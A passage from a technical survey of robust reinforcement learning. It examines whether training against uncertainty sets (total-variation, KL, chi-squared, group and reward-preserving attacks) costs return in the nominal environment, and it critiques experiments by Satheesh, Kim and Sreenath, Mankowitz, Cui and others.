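Maximizing an average over models also limits how much nominal return the agent gives up for robustness. If the nominal model has weight w, the best policy loses at most (1−w)/w units of nominal return for each unit it gains, on average, under the other models. With w = 0.8, the limit is a quarter of a unit. A worst-case objective has no such limit, and in the earlier two-action example the agent gave up 0.20 to gain 0.01.

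The average is easier to maximise if a new model applies at every step, independently of the earlier ones, than if one model applies for the whole task. In the first case, Grand-Clément's notes show that only the average transition probabilities matter, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP. In the second, the problem is intractable in general, even with only two possible models. Most deployments are closer to the second case, since a robot's motors, for example, don't change from one step to the next.

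Xu and Mannor (2010) use nested sets, each with a confidence level, which need less information than a full probability distribution. Suppose a designer is 90% confident that a risky action fails with probability at most 0.05 and certain that it fails with probability at most 0.30. Success earns 1 and a safe action earns 0.8. An agent that prepares for the worst case in the outer set values the risky action at 0.70 and chooses the safe action. With nested sets, the worst permitted distribution puts 90% on a failure rate of 0.05 and 10% on 0.30, which averages to 0.075. The risky action is then worth 0.925, so the agent takes it.

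This calculation also assumes a new draw at every step. Grand-Clément's notes prove that the resulting set of average models is still rectangular across states, so nesting does not rule out bad luck at every step. Ten such risky actions in a row would have a worst-case success rate of 0.46.

Group-structured sets limit the adversary in a different way. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that always assumes the human driver nearby is aggressive, so it waits until the road is completely clear and blocks traffic. In the paper's method, the agent sorts the possible environments into groups and, as it acts, updates its belief about which group it is in. The adversary can distort this belief by a limited amount, but it can't choose the worst environment within a group.

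Suppose there are four equally likely environments. A policy earns 1.0 and 0.9 in the two mild ones and 0.7 and 0.3 in the two harsh ones. An adversary that can move 10% of the probability between individual environments moves it from the best to the worst, which lowers the expected return by 0.07. If it can move probability only between the mild and harsh groups, it moves the same 10% from an average return of 0.95 to an average of 0.50, and the loss is 0.045. Xu, Huang and colleagues find that grouping leads to less conservative policies with higher optimal values. Those values are worst-case returns, and they are higher partly because the adversary is more restricted. In their experiments on control tasks and simulated football, the measured advantage is in robustness to errors in the agent's belief, not in return in the training environment.

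Some objectives instead compare the agent with a baseline policy, π_B, such as a controller already in use. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

min over P in the set of { J(π, P) − J(π_B, P) }

Choosing the baseline gives a difference of zero, so the best policy does at least as well as the baseline under every model in the set. The set includes the nominal model, so the agent earns at least as much as the baseline in the training environment. If the baseline is π₀, the best non-robust policy, the agent gives up no return there.

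This guarantee can allow little protection. In the ten-step example with the plan as the baseline, the safe alternative gains 0.20 in the worst case but loses 0.20 under the nominal model, so the agent keeps to the plan and gets no protection. A weaker baseline allows more protection, but the agent can then lose as much nominal return as the difference between π₀ and the baseline. The minimum is also harder to compute, because the same model must apply to both policies and the worst case for the difference may not separate state by state.

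### Problems that are harder to learn

The remaining cause is learning from too little data, which may leave a robust agent with a policy that is poor under every model, including the nominal one. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi and colleagues (2023) studied how many samples an agent needs to get close to the best robust return. They assumed a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. Like Chen and colleagues, they found that robust learning takes fewer samples than ordinary reinforcement learning when it uses total-variation sets, but far more when it uses chi-squared sets.

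Total-variation sets make learning easier because they reduce the differences in value between states. At every step, the adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst one with probability ρ, so being in a good state is worth less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the values of two states can differ by up to 100 in an ordinary problem, but by at most about 9 in a robust problem with ρ = 0.1. The agent therefore needs fewer samples to estimate the robust values to the same accuracy.

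A chi-squared set makes rare outcomes important. If an outcome has a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of radius 1 can raise that probability to about 1 in 100. An ordinary agent could ignore the outcome with almost no loss, but a robust agent needs an accurate estimate of what follows it, even though the outcome appears on average only once in 10,000 samples.

Learning from single transitions also introduces a bias. The worst-case average isn't a linear function of the nominal probabilities, so an agent can't estimate it by averaging over individual samples, as ordinary Q-learning does. Suppose the delivery robot uses a total-variation set of radius 0.06. If it treats each observed next state as the whole nominal distribution and averages the results, it values the wet floor at 8.04 instead of the correct 8.01. This in effect replaces the total-variation set with the contamination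 set. The error is small here and makes the robot slightly less cautious. According to *ORVIT*, methods that don't estimate the transition model either are biased for this reason or need an extreme number of samples.

An agent that learns online can sample only the states it reaches in the training environment, while the worst case may lead to others. *ORVIT* describes this as an "information deficit". In the ten-step plan, nothing ever fails during training, so the agent never observes what happens after a failure. A total-variation set still gives each step a 5% chance of failing, so the agent has to assume some value for the failed state. If it assumes zero, the plan's worst-case value is 0.60 and the agent chooses the safe option. If a failure really leaves the agent with 0.7, the correct worst-case value is 0.88, which makes the plan the better choice even under the robust objective.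 In that case, the agent loses 0.20 in the training environment because it lacks data.

Several earlier online methods for total-variation sets deal with this by assuming a fail state or a lowest value of zero, so the agent knows in advance how bad the worst case is. *ORVIT* drops the assumption. In each episode, the algorithm estimates the nominal model from all the data so far, calculates robust values, and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. It does this for chi-squared and KL sets, which contain no models that lead to states that are impossible under the nominal model. The agent can therefore reach every relevant state in training, although rare ones may take a long time to reach.

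For KL sets, the paper proves that in the hardest problems the number of samples needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the smallest nonzero transition probability under the best robust policy. An outcome that happens once in 1,000 tries can therefore raise the requirement about a thousandfold. The sample count in *ORVIT*'s guarantee also includes a factor of exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in an episode. For ten steps, that factor is about 10⁸⁷, which is far too large for the guarantee to be useful. The lower bound has no such factor, so the true requirement may be much smaller.

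## Single-agent experiments that vary the degree of robustness

Experimenters can measure C(ρ) directly by training agents at several radii, including zero, and testing each one in the unchanged training environment. The algorithm, network and training budget stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the radius. Researchers who run such sweeps are usually more interested in shifted dynamics and often don't report the return at zero shift, so readers have to infer it from results at nearby shifts.

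### Two small problems

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, adapted Q-learning to uncertain transitions for agents that can only sample from a simulator. The uncertainty set is a ball around the simulator's next-state probabilities. Each update is the ordinary Q-learning update plus a penalty equal to the most that a shift within the ball could reduce the average value of the next state. One test problem was FrozenLake, in which the agent has to cross a grid of ice squares to a goal without falling into a hole.

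The agent has no access to the simulator's probabilities, so the ball may contain impossible models, such as one with a negative chance of reaching some square. Roy and colleagues use β for how far the ball extends beyond valid probabilities, and prove that the learned Q-values are off by at most γβ/(1 − γ(1+β)) times the largest correct Q-value. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 10% at β = 0.01 and 82% at β = 0.05, and from about β = 0.11 there is no guarantee.

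They plot performance against the size of the ball on FrozenLake and on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. In their account, robust training can have an advantage while the ball contains only valid probabilities, but performance declines once the ball includes invalid ones. The radius at which this happens can be very small. In one experiment on a lake of 64 squares, the simulator moved the agent to a random square with probability 0.01 after every action. If all squares are equally likely, some have a probability of only about 0.00016, so any ball with a larger radius includes negative probabilities.

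Caution may therefore explain little of the decay. If the ball is the same size for every state and action, the penalty lowers all Q-values equally, so in a task that never ends, the radius doesn't change which actions are best. But FrozenLake ends at the goal or in a hole. If the algorithm gives those end states a value of zero, each step before the end incurs the penalty, and a large enough penalty makes falling into a nearby hole look better than taking a long path to the goal.

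The experiment also doesn't measure whether robustness lowers returns in the training environment. Roy and colleagues trained the agents on the lake with random jumps, then tested them on the true lake without the jumps. The true lake is the shifted environment for these agents, so if a robust agent does better there, robustness has helped it handle a changed environment.

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) instead varies the size of random disturbances added to the control input during training. Its main example is a linear-quadratic problem in which the controller receives only a noisy measurement of one of the two state variables. The optimal controller has an average cost of 137,300, but the system becomes unstable if the input's effect is just 0.07% stronger than in the model. If the uncertainty set includes such a change, the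 worst-case cost is infinite, so the upper bound on C(ρ) from the exact theory is also infinite.

Before adding any disturbances, Venkataraman and Seiler used gradient ascent to search for a good four-parameter controller. They ran the search from 30,000 random starting points with exact gradients, so there was no sampling noise. The best controller still had a cost of 148,800, about 8% above the optimum. It also tolerated an input 1.1% stronger than modelled, but only because the search had stopped short of the optimum. If training with disturbances had then produced a controller with a cost of 140,000, robust training would have appeared to lower the cost, even though 140,000 is still above the optimum.

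Venkataraman and Seiler report wider stability margins with disturbances, both on this system and on a simplified model of a flexible body. They describe the disturbance size as a setting that trades performance for robustness. Their disturbances are random rather than worst-case, so the method is closer to averaging over models than to planning for the least favourable one.

### Radius zero against radius one

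Satheesh and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, using three standard algorithms (PPO, DDPG and SAC) on four simulated robots. They first trained PPO on Hopper at several fixed radii and plotted the returns under increasing disturbance. Agents trained with small radii performed poorly under disturbance, while those trained with large radii learned overly cautious, suboptimal policies.

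The tables compare only two fixed settings, a radius of 0 and a KL radius of 1, along with several schedules that change the radius during training. Each agent trained for a million steps, and each result is an average over five seeds. The tables contain no returns at zero shift. The mildest change in dynamics rescales each physical parameter by a random factor within 10% of its normal value, and it gives these returns:

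| Robot | Algorithm | Radius 0 | Fixed radius 1 | Change | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 1,468 | 1,517 | +3% | 2,339 |
| HalfCheetah | DDPG | 7,509 | 7,777 | +4% | 9,197 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 8,130 | 8,067 | −1% | 8,666 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 1,625 | 477 | −71% | 2,015 |
| Walker2d | DDPG | 792 | 800 | +1% | 1,447 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 4,130 | 4,001 | −3% | 5,212 |
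| Hopper | PPO | 1,083 | 529 | −51% | 1,280 |
| Hopper | DDPG | 675 | 815 | +21% | 993 |
| Hopper | SAC | 1,866 | 1,782 | −4% | 2,645 |

Returns measured under a small shift are a poor substitute for returns in the training environment, as the fourth robot, Humanoid, shows. The ordinary SAC agent earned 2,718 on it when one action in ten was random, but only 142 when the physics varied by up to 10%. Its return in the training environment is presumably at least 2,718, so the 142 is almost useless for estimating it.

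In seven of the nine rows, the 95% intervals for radius 0 and fixed radius 1 overlap. The two large losses both come from PPO, and they don't seem to have come with greater robustness. A robust policy that gives up return in familiar conditions should do better in difficult ones, but on Walker2d and Hopper the fixed-radius PPO agents did worse than the ordinary ones at all 15 combinations of disturbance type and strength. With physics varying by up to 50%, for example, the fixed-radius Hopper agents earned 267 and the ordinary ones 416. This suggests that the fixed-radius agents never learned the task properly, though the comparison isn't conclusive because these disturbances aren't the worst case in the KL set. Satheesh and colleagues also describe PPO's learning curve on Hopper as flat at the fixed radius.

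This is consistent with theory. Satheesh and colleagues describe the simulator's dynamics as deterministic, so each action in each state has exactly one possible next state. A KL set contains no transition that the nominal model rules out, so here it contains only the nominal model, whatever the radius. The best robust policy is then the best ordinary policy, and solving the robust problem exactly does not lower the return in the nominal model.

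The loss can come from how the algorithm calculates the worst case. With one possible next state, the value it uses for the future is

max over β of { V(s′) − β·ρ }

where β is an auxiliary variable that can't be negative (and is unrelated to Roy and colleagues' β). The maximum is at β = 0, which leaves the ordinary value V(s′). In practice a neural network supplies β, and until its output shrinks to zero the algorithm subtracts a penalty that has no basis in the uncertainty set. On Walker2d and Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a penalty at every step could make falling early look attractive. HalfCheetah has no such ending, and PPO lost nothing there. But DDPG and SAC kept their returns on all three robots, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation.

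Increasing the radius gradually recovered part of the lost return. With a schedule that raised the radius steadily from 0 to 1 over training, PPO earned 896 on Walker2d under the mildest physics changes, compared with 477 at a fixed radius of 1 and 1,625 without robustness. Both robust agents finished training at the same radius, so some of the fixed-radius agent's lost return must come from the difficulty of starting at 1.

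### A schedule that adapts to the agent

The adaptive schedule in the last column of the table is Satheesh and colleagues' own method. It starts at a radius of 0 and changes it after each round of training:

new ρ = ρ − λ · { γ/(1−γ) · average β + 2α · (ρ − target) }

The second term pulls the radius towards the target of 1, and the first holds it back while β is large. λ sets the step size and α sets the strength of the pull. The radius stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens below the target if β is positive. With γ = 0.99, α = 1 and an average β of 0.002, it stops at about 0.90. The adaptive agents may therefore have finished with a smaller radius than the fixed-radius agents, which would make the two harder to compare.

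Satheesh and colleagues call β the marginal cost of robustness, and they prove that a fixed policy's robust return falls at a rate of γ/(1−γ) times the average β as the radius grows. This decline differs from C(ρ) because the policy doesn't change, so its return in the training environment stays the same.

With the mildest physics changes, the adaptive agents earned between 7% and 103% more than the ordinary ones in all 12 combinations of robot and algorithm. If robustness lowered their return in familiar conditions, their lead should shrink as the changes get milder. But in 11 of the 12 cases, the lead in points was larger with 10% changes than with 50% changes. The percentage lead was larger in six cases and smaller in six, so it doesn't depend consistently on the size of the change.

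The learning curves support this. The algorithm collects its experience in the undisturbed simulator and applies the worst case only when it calculates values, so returns during training are close to returns at zero shift. According to Satheesh and colleagues, the adaptive agents frequently do better than the ordinary ones during training as well. In those cases robust training raised the measured return, which is possible only if the ordinary agents were still well short of their best. This was clearly so on HalfCheetah, where ordinary PPO reached 1,468 and ordinary SAC reached 8,130.

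Satheesh and colleagues suggest that worst-case perturbations improve exploration by adding variety to the transitions. But the agents never experience those perturbations, so any effect on exploration must come through the altered values. Lower values could also help by correcting overestimates. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need a control that lowers values in the same way without an uncertainty set.

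The 24.1% average gain under disturbances is relative to the second-strongest method, which isn't always the ordinary agent.

### Attacks that leave part of the return within reach

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, control the degree of robustness through return instead of distance. An attack is allowed only if an agent that adapts to it can still earn

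worst-case return + α · (nominal return − worst-case return)

Setting α = 0 allows the full worst case, and α = 1 allows no attack that lowers the achievable return. If the best achievable return is 10 without an attack and 2 under the strongest one, α = 0.7 requires that at least 7.6 remain achievable. The attack strength can vary by state. For example, a strong attack on a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross could make the task impossible, so only a weak one is allowed there.

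Apart from a small correction, the agent switches to a safer action only if its worst-case gain exceeds α/(1−α) times its loss under the nominal model. In the earlier one-step example, the safe action loses 0.20 under the nominal model and gains ρ − 0.2 in the worst case. At α = 0.7 the gain has to exceed 0.47, so the agent keeps the risky action until ρ = 0.67 rather than switching at ρ = 0.2. For a single decision, this rule is the same as maximizing Xu and Mannor's weighted average of nominal and worst-case return.

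A very large uncertainty set can eliminate the loss in nominal return. Schott and colleagues prove that if the strongest attack reduces every action in every state to the same minimum value, then for any α above zero the attacked problem is the nominal one with rescaled rewards. The best nominal policy is therefore still optimal under attack, so C(ρ) is zero at the largest radii even if it is positive at intermediate ones.

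They tested changed dynamics only on a small grid, where they computed the policies from a known model. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering certain squares on the way. The ordinary policy goes to the goal. The fully robust policy avoids the path to it and gives up the reward, while the policy with α = 0.3 reaches the goal. This result fits the theory, but it comes from a single grid, and the algorithm for intermediate α is guaranteed to find only a locally stable solution.

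In the larger experiment, Schott and colleagues took a SAC agent that had already learned HalfCheetah and kept training it while an attacker distorted its observations. Some agents trained against distortions of a fixed size, some against random sizes up to 0.5, and others against reward-preserving attacks with different values of α. Because the attacks target observations, the experiment contrasts with the studies of dynamics and can't be used to estimate C(ρ).

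Agents trained with reward-preserving attacks kept a high return without an attack at every value of α, while training against large fixed distortions made the return without an attack collapse. Under attack with distortions of size 0.2, values of α between about 0.5 and 0.8 worked best, and α = 0.7 gave the best results over the whole range of sizes. The agent trained with α = 0.7 also earned more than the agents trained on random sizes, both with and without an attack.

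The design makes it easier to keep the original return because the agents had already learned the task and only had to avoid forgetting it. The attacker also usually used less than the permitted strength, because it drew the size of each distortion from a distribution weighted towards small values. If 10% of draws exceed the limit, the average distortion is 43% of the limit. A fair estimate of how much the attacks lower the return would also need a control agent that gets the same extra training without attacks.

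### The shape of the curve

In the one-step example, the loss is zero up to a certain radius, then jumps and stays constant. The experiments loosely fit a curve that is flat at first and falls later, but none confirms a jump. On FrozenLake the fall may come from invalid probabilities, and on HalfCheetah the collapse at large fixed strengths comes from distorted observations. Satheesh and colleagues' tables have only two fixed radii, too few to show the curve's shape.

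A return that stays flat at small radii is also weak evidence for a jump. In linear-quadratic control, the loss is proportional to the square of a small disturbance, so the return looks flat at first even without a jump. And if the smallest nonzero radius in a sweep is already past a jump, the return seems to fall from the start.

Averaging over seeds can also hide a jump. Suppose five runs of the one-step example estimate the rewards slightly differently and switch to the safe action at radii of 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24. Each run loses 0.20 when it switches, but the average loss is 0.08 at a radius of 0.19, 0.12 at 0.21 and 0.20 at 0.25, so the average return seems to fall gradually. Plotting each run separately would show two groups of returns. This may have happened with the fixed-radius PPO agents on Hopper, whose 95% interval was 529 ± 383, compared with 1,083 ± 122 for the ordinary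 agents. A few successful runs among several failures would produce an interval that wide.

Even a fine sweep with many seeds can mislead if the experimenters tune the learning rate and other settings only at radius zero. Robust training with total-variation or contamination sets shrinks the differences in value between states. SAC gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, and a bonus that suits ordinary training can outweigh these smaller differences. The agent then acts too randomly and loses return, and the experimenters could wrongly attribute the loss to the radius when a smaller bonus might have prevented it. Satheesh and colleagues found stable results when they varied the settings of their adaptive schedule by an order of magnitude, but this doesn't test whether the base algorithms needed different settings at different radii.

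Retuning at every radius, with the same number of attempts each time, would remove this bias. Experimenters can also compare the robust and ordinary agents, each under the model least favourable to it. If the robust agent does worse, it hasn't solved the robust problem, and its loss of return in the training environment is weak evidence about C(ρ). Starting the robust agent from the ordinary policy and continuing to train both for the same number of steps would make this failure less likely.

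## Single-agent comparisons in the training environment, including those where robust training won

Radius sweeps change only an algorithm's radius. An engineer choosing a method for a real robot needs to compare a complete robust method with a good ordinary one. The two usually differ in more than the radius, so if the robust method earns lower returns, robustness may have little to do with it. Sometimes the robust method earns higher returns.

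### A drone with a hanging payload

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, simulated a quadrotor drone that carries a payload on a flexible cable and has to move it along a set path. Their method, RAPO, builds on PPO and uses KL sets. A KL set around a deterministic simulator contains only that simulator, so they run several copies of it with different physical parameters and centre the set on the mixture of the copies. For each state and action, the algorithm samples next states from the copies and values the future at

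−(1/η) · log( average of exp(−η·V) ) − ε/η

Here ε is the radius, V is the value of a sampled next state, and η controls how heavily low-value next states count. The logarithm term approaches the ordinary average as η goes to zero and the lowest value in the sample as η grows. A neural network learns the η for each state and action that keeps the shift within the radius. RAPO also samples more often from the copies in which the current policy does badly, up to a second KL limit.

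Kim and Sreenath compare RAPO with ordinary PPO and three older methods of preparing for a shift. PPO-DR uses domain randomisation, training across random physical settings that are weighted equally. EPOpt concentrates on the settings where the policy does worst. RARL, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second agent to disturb the first. The table gives the average distance between the payload and its path, so lower is better.

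| Method | Error in training range (cm) | Difference from PPO | Error under shift (cm) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | – | 18.2 | 40% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | +0.1 (1%) | 9.4 | 0% |
| PPO-DR | 7.8 | +0.3 (4%) | 14.6 | 12% |
| RARL | 8.4 | +0.9 (12%) | 15.2 | 25% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | +1.6 (21%) | 13.9 | 16% |

All four alternatives were less accurate than ordinary PPO in the training range. RAPO lost the least accuracy there and nearly halved PPO's error under the shift. EPOpt and RARL lost much more and protected less, so most of their loss wasn't necessary for robustness. Even plain domain randomisation beat RARL in every column.

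RAPO's 0.1 cm difference is too small to interpret, because each error is an average over only ten trials and the table has no confidence intervals. The averages also exclude crashes, and a flight counts as a crash once the payload is more than a metre off its path, so the largest errors are left out. The crash rates are hard to interpret too, because Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 episodes, which cannot produce a rate of 12% or 16%.

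The "training range" also includes a mild shift for an agent trained only at the nominal settings. It covers payloads of up to 0.25 kg, ten times the nominal 0.025 kg, and cables of up to half a metre. If PPO was trained only at the nominal settings, its lead there could be larger than the table shows.

RAPO centres its uncertainty set on a mixture of simulator copies, so even with both KL limits at zero it would still average over the copies and wouldn't become ordinary PPO. Its loss of return relative to PPO therefore combines the effects of averaging and pessimism. PPO-DR, which only averages, lost slightly more, so there is no sign that pessimism added to the loss.

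The set may not contain the nominal model. If 16 equally weighted copies lead to 16 different next states, each copy has a KL divergence of log 16, or about 2.8, from the mixture, so a set centred on the mixture with a smaller radius excludes all of them. Kim and Sreenath prove that a policy's nominal and robust returns differ by at most an amount proportional to √ε, and they treat this as a limit on how much robustness can reduce nominal performance. The limit holds for a set centred on the training environment, but not necessarily for one centred on a mixture.

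### Walking and running robots

Kim and Sreenath also trained agents on four simulated robots (Walker2d, Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper), using five seeds per setting. They scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from half to one and a half times the normal value. Every method had the same number of rollouts and networks of the same size. They plot the returns but don't tabulate them, and report that on Walker2d RAPO's returns stay close to PPO's near the normal values and occasionally exceed them at exactly the normal value.

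These wins are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The midpoints of the mass, inertia, friction and torque plots all show the same robot, with every property at its normal value. The four plots for each robot therefore contain only one comparison in the training environment, unless Kim and Sreenath trained new agents for each plot. Also, if two methods are equally good, chance will put each ahead about half the time.

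Kim and Sreenath attribute the wins to lower variance, arguing that the exponential weighting stabilises the updates. The weighting could also destabilise them, because it relies mainly on the few worst samples. If the sampled values follow a bell curve, a KL radius of 0.5 reduces 16 samples to the equivalent of about six. More plausibly, training is steadier because RAPO samples many next states for every step it takes. On Hopper, raising the number of samples from 4 to 16 cut the standard deviation between seeds from 0.05 to 0.02, on a scale where the average return was about 0.75. An ordinary agent could also average over many next states.

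Those extra samples also make the budgets unequal. RAPO samples 16 next states per step, so it calls a simulator about 17 times for every call that PPO makes. The closest to a fair control is RAPO with both robust components switched off, which amounts to PPO on the unweighted mixture. On Walker2d, full RAPO had the highest or tied returns at settings within 20% of the normal values. The two versions share the same budget and code, so this result is better evidence than the comparison with PPO that pessimism itself did little harm. However, it doesn't compare RAPO with an agent trained only on the nominal model.

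### Learning from a fixed dataset

Cui and colleagues' DR-SAC, a robust version of soft actor-critic (SAC), learns from existing datasets without interacting with the environment. Each dataset holds a million transitions collected by a trained agent that took random actions 30% or 50% of the time.

The one task with exact zero-shift returns for both agents is Cartpole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright:

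| Method | Task | Return at zero shift | Difference from SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Cartpole | 500 | – |
| DR-SAC | Cartpole | 500 | 0 |

Cui and colleagues produced this tie deliberately by training every agent until it earned 500, the maximum, so that any later differences would come from the perturbations. That is a sensible way to compare robustness, but it rules out finding a loss in the unperturbed environment. For their other four tasks, including HalfCheetah, they plot the returns of SAC and DR-SAC.

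DR-SAC's radius was chosen for each environment by its results under perturbation. The choice was 0.5 for Pendulum, from ten values between 0.1 and 1.0. It was 0.75 for Cartpole and 0.25 for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, from four values each. This search favours DR-SAC under shifted dynamics but not at zero shift, where a smaller radius might have earned more. A tie at zero shift would therefore be more impressive than if the radius had been tuned for return without perturbation.

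Cui and colleagues' results for RFQI, an earlier robust method, show that a failure to learn can be mistaken for a loss caused by robustness. RFQI did badly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even without perturbations, but so did FQI, its non-robust counterpart. The researchers suspect the base algorithm that both methods share, because it keeps the agent close to the actions in the dataset, many of which were random.

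By default, RFQI takes 1,000 gradient steps at every update to solve for the worst case. On LunarLander, cutting this to 100 or fewer sped up training but sharply lowered the return in the unperturbed environment. The uncertainty set stayed the same, so conservatism can't explain the drop. DR-SAC needs only five steps per update, which makes such a failure less likely.

### The 2019 evidence that robust agents keep up

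Evidence against a general loss predates most of these methods. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine et al., 2019) added robustness to MPO, a standard algorithm for continuous control. The uncertainty set was three versions of the task, such as a cart with three different pole lengths. Every agent acted only in the nominal version. To update its values, the robust agent calculated the next state under all three versions and used the lowest value. A "soft-robust" agent used the average instead.

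Mankowitz and colleagues trained each agent for 30,000 episodes, with five repeats, on nine simulated tasks. The robust agent did better than the ordinary one on all nine under perturbations that neither had seen in training. For two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, they also tested the agents in the nominal environment, where they describe both the robust and the soft-robust agent as "competitive" with the ordinary one.

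In theory, we would expect a small loss here. All three versions are physically possible and similar to one another, so a policy that balances a slightly longer pole probably balances the normal one nearly as well. Pole balancing is also an easy task, and many different policies can come close to the maximum return. The result is weaker evidence about large uncertainty sets, or about tasks where the safe behaviour is clearly slower.

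Mankowitz and colleagues then tested whether the robust agent had won under perturbation only because it saw more data. The robust agent calculated three next states for every real one, so they gave the ordinary agent three times as many episodes. The ordinary agent's performance didn't improve and sometimes got worse, which they attributed to overfitting to the nominal environment. They also trained an ordinary agent with domain randomisation, using three copies that acted in the three versions of the task. The robust agent still did significantly better.

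Both controls address the advantage under shifted dynamics, so they can't show how the agents compare at zero shift. There, the ordinary agent should fit the nominal environment as closely as possible. The longer training that hurt it under perturbation may have raised its nominal return. If so, the robust agent would have looked less competitive against a fully trained ordinary agent.

Another test changed which version of the task was nominal. The main experiments used the version furthest from the perturbed test environments. With a closer one, the ordinary agent improved, but the robust agent still did at least as well. Any loss from robust training should be easier to see when the shift is smaller, and none appeared. However, the test environments still differed from the nominal one, so robust training could still cause a small loss when there is no shift.

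### How a robust agent can win

A robust agent cannot get a higher return in the training environment than an optimal ordinary agent, so when it truly does better there, the ordinary agent must have missed its own optimum for that measure of return. The simplest explanation is an undertrained or badly configured baseline. In an example from Cui and colleagues, SAC quickly reached a steady return of about −150 on one Pendulum dataset when it had a separate network for state values. Without that network, its return fluctuated and never rose above −200. A robust method compared with the weaker version could seem to improve nominal performance by a quarter even if the robust training contributed nothing.

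The control is an ordinary agent trained until its nominal return stops rising, with as many tuning attempts as the robust agent. Mankowitz and colleagues trained the ordinary agent for longer, but they report the effect under perturbation rather than in the training environment. If a robust agent's lead disappears when the ordinary agent trains for longer, robustness sped up learning but did not lead to a better final policy.

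Researchers sometimes credit exploration instead. An adversary that pushes a robot off balance during training takes it to states it would otherwise rarely visit, and the robot may discover a better way to move. This can happen with RARL, because its adversary acts in the simulator. Exploration can't explain a win for DR-SAC, which learns from a fixed dataset. RAPO and the agents trained by Mankowitz and colleagues also collect their experience under nominal dynamics, so the objection to Satheesh and colleagues' exploration account applies to them too.

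To test the exploration account, an experimenter could record the states that the adversary produces and start some of the ordinary agent's episodes from them, without any further disturbance. The ordinary agent would then train on the unusual states without the pessimistic objective. Kim and Sreenath's comparison doesn't include this control, but in their drone results RARL was less accurate than PPO in the training range, so there was no gain to explain.

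A more general explanation is that robust training corrects overestimated values. Suppose ten actions are each worth 10, and the agent's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 11.5, and the Bellman equation passes this inflated figure back to earlier states. A robust method lowers the estimates. Lowering them all equally wouldn't change the agent's choices, but KL sets penalise uncertain actions more. If the values of the next states follow a bell curve, the worst case in a set of radius ρ is exactly √(2ρ) standard deviations below their average. Cui and colleagues chose a radius of 0.5 for Pendulum, which gives a penalty of one standard deviation. Some of the spread comes from errors in the learned model, so the penalty can steer the agent away from actions it knows little about.

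Ordinary agents can also be pessimistic. Cui and colleagues give both SAC and DR-SAC several value networks and use the lowest estimate. They use two networks on three of the tasks and five on HalfCheetah and Reacher, a simulated arm. If the errors are independent, the lowest of two estimates is about 0.56 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of five is about 1.16 below. Because SAC also uses the lowest estimate, any advantage of DR-SAC is less likely to come from correcting overestimates than if SAC had a single network.

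Cui and colleagues keep the number of networks equal, which is only a partial control. A full control, which they don't run, would vary the number of networks in the ordinary agent until its predicted values were as low as the robust agent's, and would compare each agent's predicted values with its actual returns. If an ordinary agent with accurate values matches the robust agent at zero shift, the uncertainty set wasn't needed for the gain.

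### A shorter horizon and limited data

Contamination sets act like a smaller discount factor, which can help an agent that has little data. Suppose that action A gives 0.5 more reward now than action B and that both are followed by equally good futures. The agent has to estimate the future reward per step after each action, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. With γ = 0.99, that error accumulates over about 100 steps and often outweighs the 0.5. With ρ = 0.1, the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.891, and the error rarely outweighs the 0.5.

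| Data | Wrong choice, γ = 0.99 | Wrong choice, γ = 0.891 |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 43% | 2% |
| 100 times as much | 4% | close to 0% |

With little data, the robust agent earns more on average in the training environment. With a hundred times as much data, the estimation errors are a tenth as large and most of this advantage disappears. The shorter horizon lowers the robust agent's return when A and B lead to different future rewards. If B leads to 0.02 more reward per step than A, its total return is about 1.5 higher, but the robust agent nearly always chooses A, however much data it has.

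*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* comes close to isolating this effect in a car-racing experiment. The agent earns reward for each tile of track it passes, with limits on driving slowly and driving near the edge. Robustness was implemented only by lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.925 or 0.90, which cuts the horizon from 20 steps to about 13 or 10. All other settings, including the random seeds, stayed the same, and every agent was tested with a discount factor of 0.95. The agents with shorter horizons met more of the limits when engine power, inertia, braking or steering changed, and they also earned more reward under some steering changes.

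The experiment doesn't show whether a shorter horizon raises the return at zero shift. The researchers average each result over three seeds and a 1%-wide window of nearby shifts, so even the result at zero includes small changes in steering. The limits also make the results harder to interpret, because an agent that keeps away from the edge may give up reward to do so.

Repeating the comparison with different amounts of data would test whether a robust agent wins because its shorter horizon reduces estimation errors. If so, its lead should shrink as the data grow and may turn into a loss. The car-racing study changes the horizon but not the amount of data. For KL and total-variation sets, another useful control is an ordinary agent trained with the smaller discount factor. For contamination sets with a fail state worth zero, this control would reproduce the robust agent.

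Finally, the reported score differs from the training objective in some of these comparisons, as it can with exact solutions. Cui and colleagues train with a discount factor and a bonus for random behaviour, then report the total reward per episode. Switching off the bonus is an easy check, and Mankowitz and colleagues ran a similar one by repeating their experiments without the corresponding term in MPO. The robust agents still did better under perturbation, so the term didn't cause that advantage.

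### How general the loss is

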